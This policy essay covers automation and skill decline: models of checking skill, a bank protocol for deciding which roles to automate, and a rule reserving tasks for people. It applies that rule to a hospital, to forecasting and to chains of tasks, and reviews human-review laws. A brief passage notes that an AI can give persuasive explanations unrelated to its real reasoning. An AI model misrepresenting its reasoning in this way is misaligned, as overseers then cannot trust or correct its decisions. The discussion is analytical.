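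She also cites a federal estimate that human error causes 94 per cent of serious crashes. The estimate is a poor guide to how many crashes automation would prevent, because machines also make errors. The record of driverless cars already in service is better evidence. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, though the company made this comparison itself.

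Suppose driverless cars had 80 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than people. Human drivers would have to get much worse before automation increased the total number of injury crashes. If driverless cars covered half of all miles, the human crash rate could rise by 80 per cent before the total returned to its original level. If they covered only a tenth, a rise of about 9 per cent would be enough, but most drivers would still be getting plenty of practice.

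A driverless taxi doesn't rely on its passengers to take over. If it can stop safely when something goes wrong, their driving skill matters little, and it is the engineers and the staff handling unusual situations who need expertise. The case for keeping people in practice is stronger for cars whose drivers may have to take control at short notice.

A good overall record can hide weaknesses in particular conditions. A driverless car might be very safe on city streets but handle a freeway construction closure badly, so a duty to automate would have to specify where and when it applied. Trucks, the subject of Newsom's vetoes, may also perform differently from taxis.

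Lobel cites aviation as a precedent, because airlines must use the autopilot at high altitude. She describes this as taking humans out of the loop, but pilots remain in the cockpit, and other rules require them to keep up their skills. A law could similarly require hospitals to use software that finds more cancers and require radiologists to record their own reading of some scans before they see the software's result.

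## How much checking skill an organisation keeps when its automated checker improves

An organisation that bears only part of the harm from its mistakes has less reason to keep skilled staff. But even one that bears all of it may let its staff's skill decline, because a good automated checker leaves less for them to catch on an ordinary day. Gan and Gan model how far the skill would fall and what would happen if the checker then failed.

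### People and a checker looking for the same errors

In the model, staff and an automated checker both look for one kind of error, such as a security flaw in a software update. Staff get evidence from basic tests that need no special training, from the checker and from their own skill. When the checker fails, they have only the tests and their skill.

Staff lose 15 per cent of their skill each period. The organisation can restore it through separate training or through practice, which means doing routine work by hand and giving up the speed of automation. It chooses the mix that minimises the combined cost of practice, training and missed errors over time. The result does not depend on complacency, because the organisation knows that skill fades and that the checker sometimes fails.

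The key condition is that a better checker lowers the value of an extra unit of human skill while the checker works. Gan and Gan measure evidence on a scale where the different sources add up. Basic tests contribute 0.25, the weakest checker 2.25 and the strongest 16. If the total is *E* and staff wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound work, they find a share Φ(√*E* − 1.645) of the errors, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula gives these detection rates:

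| Checker | Errors found with 1 unit of skill | Errors found with 2 units of skill |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weakest, working | 59% | 68% |
| Strongest, working | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Failed | 30% | 44% |

With the strongest checker working, the second unit of skill catches fewer than two more errors per thousand. It would catch 14 more per hundred during a failure, but the checker works 80 per cent of the time. The organisation therefore keeps less skill as its checker improves. After a long spell without failures, the illustration looks like this:

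| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Units of skill | Errors found, checker working | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found ten periods later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strongest checker stops routine practice and keeps only a little training, because the first units of training cost less than practice. When the checker fails, its staff do only slightly better than people with no special training, who would find 12.6 per cent of errors. The staff start retraining at once, so most of the gap closes within ten periods.

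This can still be a reasonable choice. Over a long run that includes failures, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, and the one with the weakest misses 15.0 per cent. During failures alone, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 41.3 per cent and the one with the weakest misses 23.0 per cent. The long-run average is a less reliable guide when nobody knows how often a rare failure happens. Errors may also be more common during failures, for example if a system change both disables the checker and introduces faults.

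Average uptime also doesn't show how long failures last. In the illustration, a failure lasts about eight periods on average. With the intermediate checker, the first unit of skill is worth 1.98 in the model's cost units while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. If failures were equally common but independent from one period to the next, that unit would be worth 2.46 in both cases. Long failures therefore give the organisation more reason to rebuild skill after the checker fails, but less reason to hold it beforehand.

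### Why retraining can't replace a reserve

In a separate example, staff need a skill level of 1 to meet a detection target without the checker. They lose 10 per cent of their skill each period, and training that starts when the checker fails takes four periods to have any effect. Staff who begin at exactly 1 meet the target for the first decision but miss it for the next three, as their skill falls to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729.

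To have a skill level of 1 at the fourth decision, they need to start with 1/0.9³, or 1.372. The calculation includes only three losses because no skill has faded before the first decision and the new training takes effect in time for the fifth. If training took eight periods to take effect, the starting level would have to be 2.09.

An organisation needs a smaller reserve if it already has recruits in training. If recruits due to finish one period into the failure add 0.2, a starting level of 1.15 is enough. The reserve can also be smaller if the failure is short or if working without the checker quickly restores skill.

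### The cost of a minimum detection rate

Suppose a regulator requires staff to be able to find at least half of all errors without the checker at any time. Gan and Gan calculate what this would add to an organisation's total cost per period, which includes the harm from missed errors. Each organisation starts with 2.5 units of skill:

| Checker | Lowest total cost | Extra cost of the 50% minimum |
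|---|---:|---:|
| Weakest | 1.835 | 0 |
| Intermediate | 1.203 | 0 |
| Strongest | 0.701 | 0.106 |

The requirement adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because those organisations would keep enough skill anyway. With the strongest checker it raises the total cost by about 15 per cent, but that is still less than half the total cost with the weakest checker. A stricter target would be much harder to meet, because finding 90 per cent of errors without a checker takes 8.31 units of skill, more than three times as much as finding half.

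An organisation that bears only 30 per cent of the harm keeps much less skill than one that bears all of it. With the intermediate checker, its staff find 23 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 per cent. The minimum would add 0.117 to its own costs, so it would have more reason to oppose the requirement.

Staff can also find more errors during a failure by accepting more false alarms. If staff with the strongest checker flagged 20 per cent of sound work instead of 5 per cent, they would find 50.6 per cent of errors at the start of a failure instead of 21.5 per cent, with no extra skill. They would also delay four times as much sound work. Some organisations might need little or no human reserve because they could use a second checker or stop work until the first one returned.

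### What the model assumes

Gan and Gan chose the parameters behind all these figures to illustrate the mechanism and did not measure them in any workplace. A period could be a week or a year.

The model assumes that people contribute their own evidence, that they recognise at once when the checker has failed, and that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. It leaves out automation bias. If staff defer to the checker while it is working, their skill adds less than the formula implies.

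The key condition can also fail because some tools make expert interpretation more valuable, so a better tool could give an organisation more reason to train people. Even in this model, the condition isn't guaranteed if the checker is weak and the highest false-alarm rate the organisation tolerates is below about 2.3 per cent. The decline in unaided detection at the Polish colonoscopy clinics resembles the model's prediction, but this doesn't show that an organisation's choices about practice caused the decline.

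### Which workers firms keep in practice

Managers may let skill decline even if this eventually lowers output. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) model a decision-maker who knows that using AI erodes a worker's skill but values early gains more than later losses. With one set of parameters, the best plan is to use AI for 12.5 per cent of the work. Output rises by 11 per cent at first, then settles 1.6 per cent below where it started. If the decision-maker discounts the future at 30 per cent a year instead of 10, AI does a quarter of the work and output ends up 6 per cent lower.

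In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) ask which workers a firm would keep practised. In their two-period model, AI does the task better than the worker when it works, so involving the worker lowers output today but builds skill for when the AI fails. They separate the AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works).

With only one employer, a more capable AI doesn't change how much practice the firm provides. This differs from Gan and Gan's result because this firm needs the worker's skill only when the AI is down, and the quality of the AI's normal output doesn't affect how useful the skill is then. A more reliable AI does reduce practice, since the firm expects to need the worker less often.

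A more reliable AI also makes skill harder to maintain, because workers learn partly by taking over when it fails. With the learning and forgetting rates from one of Singh and colleagues' examples, a worker has to take part in 57 per cent of the work to maintain their skill if the AI fails 45 per cent of the time, and in 92 per cent if it fails 5 per cent of the time.

A single employer gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, who gain the most from it and whose wages rise least as they improve. This pattern can reverse when workers can move to other firms. If firms pay similar wages, they compete by offering jobs that build valuable skills. They favour workers who are almost as good as the AI, because involving these workers reduces output only slightly and extra skill is worth more to them. In this case, a more capable AI increases practice, but a more reliable one can increase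 or reduce it. Where workers care little about gaining skills, competing firms provide less practice than a single employer would, because trained staff may take their skills elsewhere.

In one example, two identical firms end up with opposite policies. One keeps its workers fully involved and earns 7.465 per worker. The other provides no practice, draws on the skilled workers the first firm has trained, and earns 7.732. The AI in these numerical examples fails between 35 and 72 per cent of the time, far more than most organisations would tolerate, so the sizes of the effects mean little. The incentives are more plausible, and competition for staff could leave novices with the least practice and make never-skilling more common.

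### Scoring roles at a bank

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a way to decide which roles to automate. They work at the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander. Under their protocol, an analyst first checks that automation would bring a net benefit of at least 15 per cent. If it wouldn't, people keep the role. The analyst then scores four risks from 0 to 1, in order, and stops at the first score of 0.70 or more:

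| Risk from automating the role | Result if the score is too high |
|---|---|
| Loss of tacit knowledge | People keep the role |
| Loss of resilience | People keep the role |
| Conflict with present or future regulation | AI does the work under human supervision |
| Loss of trust | AI assists and a person decides |

The tacit knowledge score combines how hard the knowledge is to write down (weighted 0.4), how hard it is to replace (0.3) and the damage an error would cause (0.3). The resilience score covers whether staff could continue by hand, how they deal with unusual cases and how many other automated systems depend on the role. If a role passes all four tests but its weighted average is at least 0.60, AI does the work under human supervision.

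Rodríguez Arias and colleagues apply the protocol to four invented role profiles. They would automate invoice entry, which has an average risk of 0.10. People would still review major software designs, because that task has a tacit knowledge score of 0.80, and would still respond first to system breakdowns, because that task has a resilience score of 0.82. AI would help coach managers, with a person in charge.

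Experts at the laboratory agreed on the weights among themselves. The protocol isn't official Santander policy. A study comparing its scores with the results of past automation decisions has not yet produced findings, and nobody has measured whether two analysts would describe the same role the same way.

The resilience formula seems to score threat detection backwards. A role whose staff detect new kinds of threat scores about 0.17 lower than an otherwise identical role whose staff don't, and the lower score makes the role easier to automate. But losing people who notice new threats should make a bank less resilient.

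The protocol also gives a warning when at least 80 per cent of the working time in a process is automated, because a series of individually safe decisions can leave nobody able to run the whole process. But the warning doesn't apply if regulation requires human involvement at any step. In a five-step loan process, one step with required supervision would cancel the warning, even if the supervisor had never done the other four.

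### Comparing four policies

The Santander protocol determines who does the work, but it doesn't check whether people who keep a role stay good at it. Gan and Gan's cost formulas allow a rough comparison of policies that aim to preserve the skill itself. Suppose an organisation could use the strongest checker. Under the strict reading, the complementarity-only rule bars it, because people could find the same errors with enough time. The other three policies leave it running, and the comparison sets each at the level needed to find half of all errors without it:

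| Policy | Routine work kept for practice | Errors found in normal running | Errors found without the checker | Cost of practice and training per period |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No policy | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 0.02 |
| Complementarity-only rule | 100% | 80% | 80% | 0.85 |
| Practice floor alone | 74% | 99.6% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Simulator training alone | 0% | 99.6% | 50% | 0.33 |
| Tested minimum of unaided performance | 31% | 99.6% | 50% | 0.28 |

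The complementarity-only rule preserves the most skill, but staff miss a fifth of all errors every day. If the organisation kept the checker and spent the same 0.85 on practice and training, it would still find 80 per cent of errors when the checker failed, and 99.9 per cent when it worked. The rule's main advantage is that the organisation needs skilled staff every day and so has its own reasons to keep them, whereas under the other policies someone has to make sure that it does.

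The comparative reading of the rule works badly here. It would bar the weakest checker because, on its own, that checker would find 44 per cent of errors, fewer than practised staff. Yet staff get better results with it and keep most of their skill. The rule would allow the strongest checker, which would find 99 per cent of errors alone but leads the organisation to give up practice.

A practice floor preserves whatever skills the routine work exercises, but it slows the work. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, simulated floors of different sizes. Having people do 20 per cent of tasks without AI raised their long-run ability by 92 per cent, but only from 0.159 to 0.305 on a scale where 1 is full ability. Ability passed 0.5, the level they treat as resilient, only when the floor reached 40 per cent. They estimate that productivity would fall by about 20 per cent on the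 days without AI. These results only weakly support any particular floor, because Park and colleagues assumed how skill fades and based one of the forgetting rates on the disputed Polish colonoscopy results. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) supports the general idea with a different model, in which preserving practice weakens the cycle where losing skill makes people rely more on AI.

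Simulator training preserves the skills its designers choose to include, without slowing routine work. The comparison with on-the-job practice assumes that skill gained in a simulator is equally useful. Gan and Gan cite a meta-analysis in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training. But a simulator may not reproduce the variety of ordinary work.

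A tested minimum is the cheapest policy in the table because the organisation can choose its own mix of practice and training, but the table leaves out the cost of the tests, which could be substantial. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in work that experts have verified, then counting misses and false alarms. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases could distinguish staff who find half of the errors from those who find 90 per cent, but it couldn't detect the skill they lose in one period. It would also show only whether they can find the kinds of error the testers planted.

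*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts this kind of test with a checklist. An auditor using a checklist might confirm that supervisors have had training and can reach a stop button. A practical test would show whether they notice and correct bad output. The checklist would be much cheaper, but a supervisor could satisfy every item and still miss most errors.

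A test doesn't necessarily create skill. Yao favours contests without AI for programmers, partly because they screen out people who have relied on it too heavily. A firm could similarly pass its test by hiring people other firms had trained. Requiring every firm to provide a minimum amount of practice would make this harder.

The two policies therefore work better together. Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three elements of the rules for reactor operators: a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular unaided tests, and supervised work for anyone who falls short. If the minimum were tied to a detection target, a team that did badly on its test would have to do more unaided checking, while one that passed comfortably could leave more of the routine work to the automated checker.

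## Applying the rule to a general-purpose model

The automated checker in Gan and Gan's model looks for one kind of error, so a regulator applying the complementarity-only rule would need to make only one decision about it. General-purpose AI is harder to classify because one system can do many unrelated kinds of task, some better than people and some worse, and its users can give it a new one with every request. The rule therefore has to apply to each use separately.

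### Ten uses in one hospital

Suppose a hospital gives its staff one such model, which does nine of the ten tasks below better than they do. The exception is comforting a confused patient. The strict reading bars all ten uses, because people with ample time could do any of the tasks. As with polyp detection, the answers under the performance reading depend on whether the model has to outdo the hospital's own staff or the best team that anyone could assemble:

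| Use | Performance reading, own staff | Performance reading, best possible team | Comparative reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a routine discharge letter | Barred | Barred | Allowed |
| Summarise a 3,000-page record in two minutes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Check each prescription for dangerous interactions within a minute | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |
| Interpret for a Tigrinya speaker at 3 a.m. | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |
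| Suggest diagnoses in a rare case | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |
| Search two million old records for a side effect within a week | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |
| Fix a fault in the booking software by tomorrow | Barred | Barred | Allowed |
| Forecast next week's admissions | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |
| Prove within a week that a drug pump's software never exceeds the set dose | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
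| Comfort a confused patient over a video link | Barred | Barred | Barred |

The hospital can use the model for none, two, seven or nine of these tasks, depending on which reading of the rule applies and whose ability counts. For diagnosis and forecasting, the answer also depends on how much accuracy the hospital requires. If it requires only the accuracy its staff already achieve, it can't use the model for either task under the performance reading.

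The rule also doesn't say how expensive human labor must be before a task counts as beyond human ability. If a person needs five minutes to read each old record, reading two million takes about 167,000 hours. About 4,200 people could finish in a 40-hour week, for $5 million at $30 an hour. The search is therefore within human ability, though no hospital would pay for it.

Anyone testing people against AI has to make similar choices about tools and time. Margondai and colleagues describe a test in which an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80 per cent of 304 published medical cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20 per cent. But the doctors were generalists, the cases were unusually difficult, and the researchers didn't let the doctors search the internet or consult colleagues. In another comparison, published in 2025, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when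 both had two hours, but with 32 hours the experts scored twice as high as the agents. AI has improved a lot since then, but the result still shows that which side scores higher can depend on the time limit.

Someone would also have to keep the list of permitted uses up to date. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses an American database of about 18,000 work tasks. At one working day per task, testing a new model on all of them would take about 80 person-years, and the next model would probably arrive before the testers finished. Hospitals and developers would push for more permitted uses, and staff whose jobs were at risk would push for fewer, much as the railways and the firemen's union did.

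### Which forecasters set the standard

AI and the best human forecasters are now so close that whether the rule allows forecasting to be automated depends on which human standard is used. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. A person was still second on 20 August, according to the leaderboard in de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Under the comparative reading, a hospital might conclude that it could now automate its forecasting.

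A separate comparison on Metaculus ended in a statistical tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Scores varied so much between questions that a true lead of about six points for either side would also fit the data. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.26 points would take more than a thousand times as many questions.

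The result also depends on which machines take part. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a system from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, while one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record means little if the questions are easy, so forecasters can only be ranked against each other. Credentials don't show who forecasts well either. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the cold war.

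ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. In July 2026, the institute concluded that AI had probably caught up with them (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The test also includes questions from prediction markets, where traders bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that no forecaster, human or machine, had clearly beaten the market price supplied with those questions.

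| Human standard | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Typical member of the public | October 2025 | AI ahead |
| Superforecasters | July 2026 | Probably level |
| Market price | August 2026 | AI not clearly ahead |
| Entrants in the Metaculus Cup | September 2026 | AI first and second |
| Team of ten professionals | Summer 2026 | Statistical tie |
| Four best individual professionals | Summer 2026 | People ahead of every bot |

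Under the performance reading, the deadline may matter more than any of these scores. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. The hospital could therefore use AI for a forecast due tomorrow but would have to hire people for an equally difficult one due in three months.

### How progress changes the rule

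A list of permitted uses can go out of date within a year. In the second quarter of 2025, the professional forecasters led the best bots by 20 points per question. By spring 2026, their lead was 1.25 points. A regulator who reserved forecasting for people in mid-2025 would have had good evidence for doing so, but that justification would have largely disappeared by the following spring.

Regulators can't reliably plan for such changes. In June 2026, the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level mathematics problems, as Howlett reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026). That summer, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of very hard mathematical questions, by the end of the year. In November, a proof found with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Alexander notes that forecasters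 have underestimated AI progress every year.

The comparative reading permits more automation as machines improve. If machines eventually did everything better than people, it would permit automating every task and would no longer preserve any human practice. People would then have the least experience of the work when they had the most machines to oversee.

The strict reading has the opposite problem, because a task that people can do stays reserved for them however good machines become. Suppose a hospital's pharmacists miss 200 dangerous drug interactions a year, and this year's model would miss 100. Barring the model results in 100 more missed interactions a year. If next year's model would miss 20 and its successor 4, the difference rises to 180 and then 196. The benefit of keeping the pharmacists in practice would have to grow as well to justify the ban, but a more reliable model would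 require their help less often.

It is also hard to establish that a task is beyond human ability in the strict sense. Mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, but that doesn't show that they never could. If someone finds a proof without AI in ten years, the task will have been within human ability, and the strict reading would have barred AI from it.

### Chains of tasks

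So far the rule has treated each task as separate, but useful work often combines several. For example, a doctor referring a patient to a specialist might reconstruct the patient's history from old records, work out which treatments failed and write a letter. Demirer and colleagues model such work as a sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand or have AI attempt it, checking each result until the AI succeeds. AI can also do several consecutive steps as a chain, with the worker checking only the last one.

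This saves checking time but makes each attempt more likely to fail, because every step has to succeed. The expected time for a chain is the time needed to check its last step, divided by the probability that all the steps succeed. One of their examples has these figures:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected time with AI, checked separately |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
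| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If "better" means faster, the comparative reading assigns the first two steps to people and the third to AI, for a total of 35.4 units of time. A chain of all three steps takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units. The chain is much faster even though AI is bad at the second step, mainly because nobody has to spend 25 units on the first.

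Barring AI from only the second step would raise the total back to 35.4, because the first step could no longer be part of a chain, and checking it separately takes longer than doing it by hand. The strict reading, which keeps all three steps for people, would raise the total only a little further, to 39.

The comparative reading can allow AI for a pair of steps but not for either step alone. In another of the paper's examples, a step takes 8 units of time by hand and 6 to check, and AI succeeds 70 per cent of the time. AI needs 8.6 units on average, so a person is faster. But two such steps in a row take a person 16 units, while AI can do them as a chain in 12.2. Whether the rule allows AI therefore depends on whether a regulator counts the work as one task or two. This reverses the usual logic of comparative advantage, since steps can be best left to AI even when people do each one more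 efficiently.

These totals don't measure how chains weaken oversight. The worker gets no practice at the early steps and doesn't see what happened in them. The totals also depend on the final check catching every failure. In the three-step example, about 74 per cent of the AI's attempts fail. If the check missed one failure in ten, about 22 per cent of the results the worker accepted would be wrong, compared with about 1 per cent when AI does only the third step.

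Better checking could keep most of the safety without a ban. If the worker spent twice as long on each check and missed only one failure in a hundred, about 3 per cent of accepted results would be wrong, and the chain would take about 30 units of time, still less than 35.4. But a worker who reads only the finished referral letter may be unable to notice that the AI overlooked an old allergy, however long they spend on it.

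There is some evidence that people already use AI for chains of consecutive tasks. Demirer and colleagues had a language model put the tasks in each of the database's occupations into a likely order, then marked the ones for which people used the chatbot Claude. The marked tasks came in runs with an average length of 1.45, longer than chance would produce. In 525 business processes whose order practitioners had recorded, the average was 1.16. These associations don't show that chaining caused the pattern. The short runs suggest that a step-by-step ban would have broken few long chains at the time, but Demirer and colleagues expect chains to lengthen as AI becomes more reliable.

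### Doing a task and checking the result

The most serious objection to the rule is that it sorts tasks by whether people can do them, while oversight depends on whether people can check the result. The two often differ:

| | People can check the result | People can't reliably check the result |
|---|---|---|
| People can do the task | Hurricane forecasts | Long-range policy advice of the kind a committee writes |
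| People can't do the task | Factoring a 270-digit number; machine-checked proofs too long for people to write | Long-range policy advice based on more evidence than any team could read |

Factoring means finding the smaller numbers that multiply to give a larger one. Nobody could factor a suitably chosen 270-digit number by hand, even in a lifetime. But if a machine gives two factors of 135 digits each, a person can check the answer by multiplying them. By hand, that takes 18,225 single-digit multiplications, or about 25 hours at five seconds each, plus the additions. Any computer can do the multiplication almost instantly, so the person checking doesn't have to trust the machine that found the factors or know how it worked.

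A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language so that a separate program can verify every step. People don't need to follow the argument, but they must check that it proves the right thing. A proof that a drug pump never exceeds the set dose doesn't show that the nurse set the right dose, and it may not cover what happens when the power fails. The staff overseeing the pump therefore need an understanding of pumps and nursing more than practice at writing proofs.

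Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose are much harder to check. In October 2026, the benchmark project First Proof tested five AI systems on ten unpublished research problems (*Third Batch*, 2026). About 30 expert referees spent up to a week reviewing the solutions, even though the human proofs were at most 12 pages long. A hospital or software firm would struggle to arrange this kind of review for every result it used.

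People can forecast hurricanes, so the strict reading bars AI from doing it. But forecasters can compare each predicted path with the real one within days. That is too late to correct an evacuation order for the same storm, but over many storms they can learn how far to trust the model. For rare kinds of storm, the record may contain too few cases to judge this. Supervising fast systems such as Patriot in real time is harder because a mistake can kill people before anyone has checked it.

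Long-range policy advice offers no such record. If a model advises a government to double spending on early education because crime will fall in 20 years, nobody will see what would have happened otherwise. About a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions, which are about how one event would change the chance of another. AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The institute is now using the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see the effect. Success in a game would be encouraging but wouldn't show that the same model understood schools or crime. Some events may also be unpredictable for everyone, as *Stižu superprognostičari* (Jutarnji list, 2026, translated from The Economist) suggests.

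The rule therefore gets some of the most important cases wrong. The strict reading forbids AI hurricane forecasts, even though people can test them. No team could read millions of documents, so both the strict and performance readings could allow AI policy advice based on them, even though nobody could tell whether the advice was good.

A defender of the rule could answer that people learn to check a task by doing it. Where that is true, as in diagnosis, it is a reason to preserve practice. The argument doesn't apply to factoring, where people who could never do the task can easily check the result, or to policy advice, where even experienced advisers may never learn whether they were right.

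Even when nobody can check whether an AI's decision is right, people may be able to check how it was made. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares this to American courts reviewing expert government agencies. Judges often can't tell whether an agency made the right technical decision, but they can check that it considered the evidence and gave its real reasons, not ones it thought of afterwards. Caputo also suggests reserving some especially important decisions for people.

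Caputo calls the comparison preliminary, and it has an obvious gap, because an AI system can write a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. He hopes that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings and reasoning will help. Until those tools can reliably show how a model reached its answer, a review of the process could catch missing evidence or a broken procedure, but not necessarily bad advice.

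### Licensing narrow systems

A defender of the rule could propose licensing systems instead of uses, which could avoid many of these problems. Each system would have one fixed job, such as finding polyps, and its developer would have to show that the job was beyond human ability. Regulators could test the product before sale against a named human team with a set deadline, and make the licence expire when the comparison was likely to be out of date. They would no longer need to classify every request staff made to a general model.

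The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a detailed system of this general kind in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. His main aim is to prevent AI that people can't control, and he doesn't object to machines doing work that people can do. In the chapter "How to not build AGI", he would make developers strictly liable, without proof of fault, for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive, among other grounds. As a further safeguard, he would cap training at 10²⁷ computing operations.

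Keep The Future Human's *Appendixes* define a narrow system as one with a limited set of tasks for which its developers specifically designed and trained it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent and a driverless car is autonomous, but neither is general. Under its proposal, systems strong in only one of these three properties (intelligence, autonomy and generality) would face no requirements before training. Developers would have to register systems strong in two, and get a safety plan approved in advance for systems strong in all three.

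Aguirre would regulate a system more lightly if it performed below the level of human experts, because it would be less dangerous. The complementarity-only rule would forbid the same system because people could do its job.

Making a system narrow also doesn't keep people in practice. Autopilots, Patriot and polyp detectors are all narrow, yet they are among the main examples of systems that may weaken human skill or judgement. A licence would still need its own test of human ability, with the same choices about people, price and speed. Those choices would at least be easier for one product with a fixed purpose than for every use of a general model.

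Narrow systems are also getting harder to distinguish from general ones. All five entrants in First Proof's October test were built on general models, with extra software to direct them towards mathematics. Alexander estimated that in November 2026 specialised forecasting systems were only about six months ahead of general models. Regulators could exclude many of the best tools if they insisted on systems trained for a single purpose, but if they accepted a general model restricted to one job, anyone who got around the restriction could use all of the model's abilities. Aguirre's rules for counting computation would partly close another loophole, in which a developer evades the cap by using a large model to train a small one. The small model's total would include the computation used to train the large one, but that total doesn't measure how many tasks the small model can do.

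Hospitals could also combine narrow systems. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* favours combining components into larger systems that are general and capable, provided people can monitor and control them. But a hospital with ten separate licences could automate a whole referral and leave its doctors with no practice at any part of it. A regulator could require a person to check the work each time it passed from one system to the next. In the three-step example, those checks would bring the total to 42.4, compared with 39 for doing everything by hand, so the hospital would have no reason to use AI.

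Narrow licences are most useful for jobs with predictable inputs and results that people can check, such as reading mammograms or screening prescriptions. They would be of little use for the varied requests that make a general model valuable, and Aguirre accepts that giving up more general systems would delay some medical advances. A licence for a prescription checker could also set a minimum amount of practice for pharmacists, whether or not the task was beyond human ability.

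## Enforcing limits on AI use: human review laws and undeclared use

A regulator can inspect a narrow system as a single product. Limits on a general-purpose model are harder to enforce because staff can use the same chat window for permitted and forbidden work. Legislators have mostly avoided this problem by letting machines do the work and requiring a person to take part in the decision, but even this more modest rule is difficult to enforce.

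### California's law on discipline and dismissal

The governor of California signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, the bill's author described it as the first such law in the nation.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers automated decision systems (ADS), which are programs that use AI or statistics to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human judgement. An employer "shall not rely solely on an ADS" to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must "direct a human to corroborate the decision". The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or witness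 interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision.

The law defines neither "solely" nor "primarily", and it doesn't require the reviewer to have any training or spend any minimum time. If a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker because scanner records show slow work, a supervisor could corroborate this by looking at the same records. If the scanner was faulty, those records would wrongly support the dismissal.

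An earlier version would have made this harder. It required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to a committee analysis published by the California Legislature. The successive drafts summarised in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also removed workers' right to sue under the law and allowed, rather than required, the state's Labor Commissioner to enforce it.

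An employer that relied primarily on a system must tell the employee so in writing and confirm that a person corroborated the output. But the employer is the first to judge whether it relied primarily on the system. If it decides the software was only one factor, the employee gets no notice and may never suspect there is anything to complain about.

The law partly addresses this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. (This clause refers to "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions, wording apparently left over from an earlier draft, so lawyers may dispute how it applies to dismissals.) The shift helps only if someone finds out about the system. A manager who privately asks a chatbot whom to dismiss may leave no record that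 the employee or the state can find.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager two hours at $50 an hour, skipping it saves $100. The penalty alone makes skipping unprofitable only if the chance of being caught is above 20 per cent. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which could greatly increase the risk for a large employer.

### Competent overseers in the EU AI Act

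The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of decision. Its rules for high-risk systems apply to many uses of AI in employment, education, policing and medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system safely. The design must also help them to "remain aware" of automation bias, although a reviewer who knows about this bias can still accept a wrong answer.

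One of the article's requirements is much easier to inspect. When a system identifies someone remotely from physical features such as their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. An inspector can look for two records, though these wouldn't prove that the second person did more than agree with the first. Governments can waive the requirement in policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

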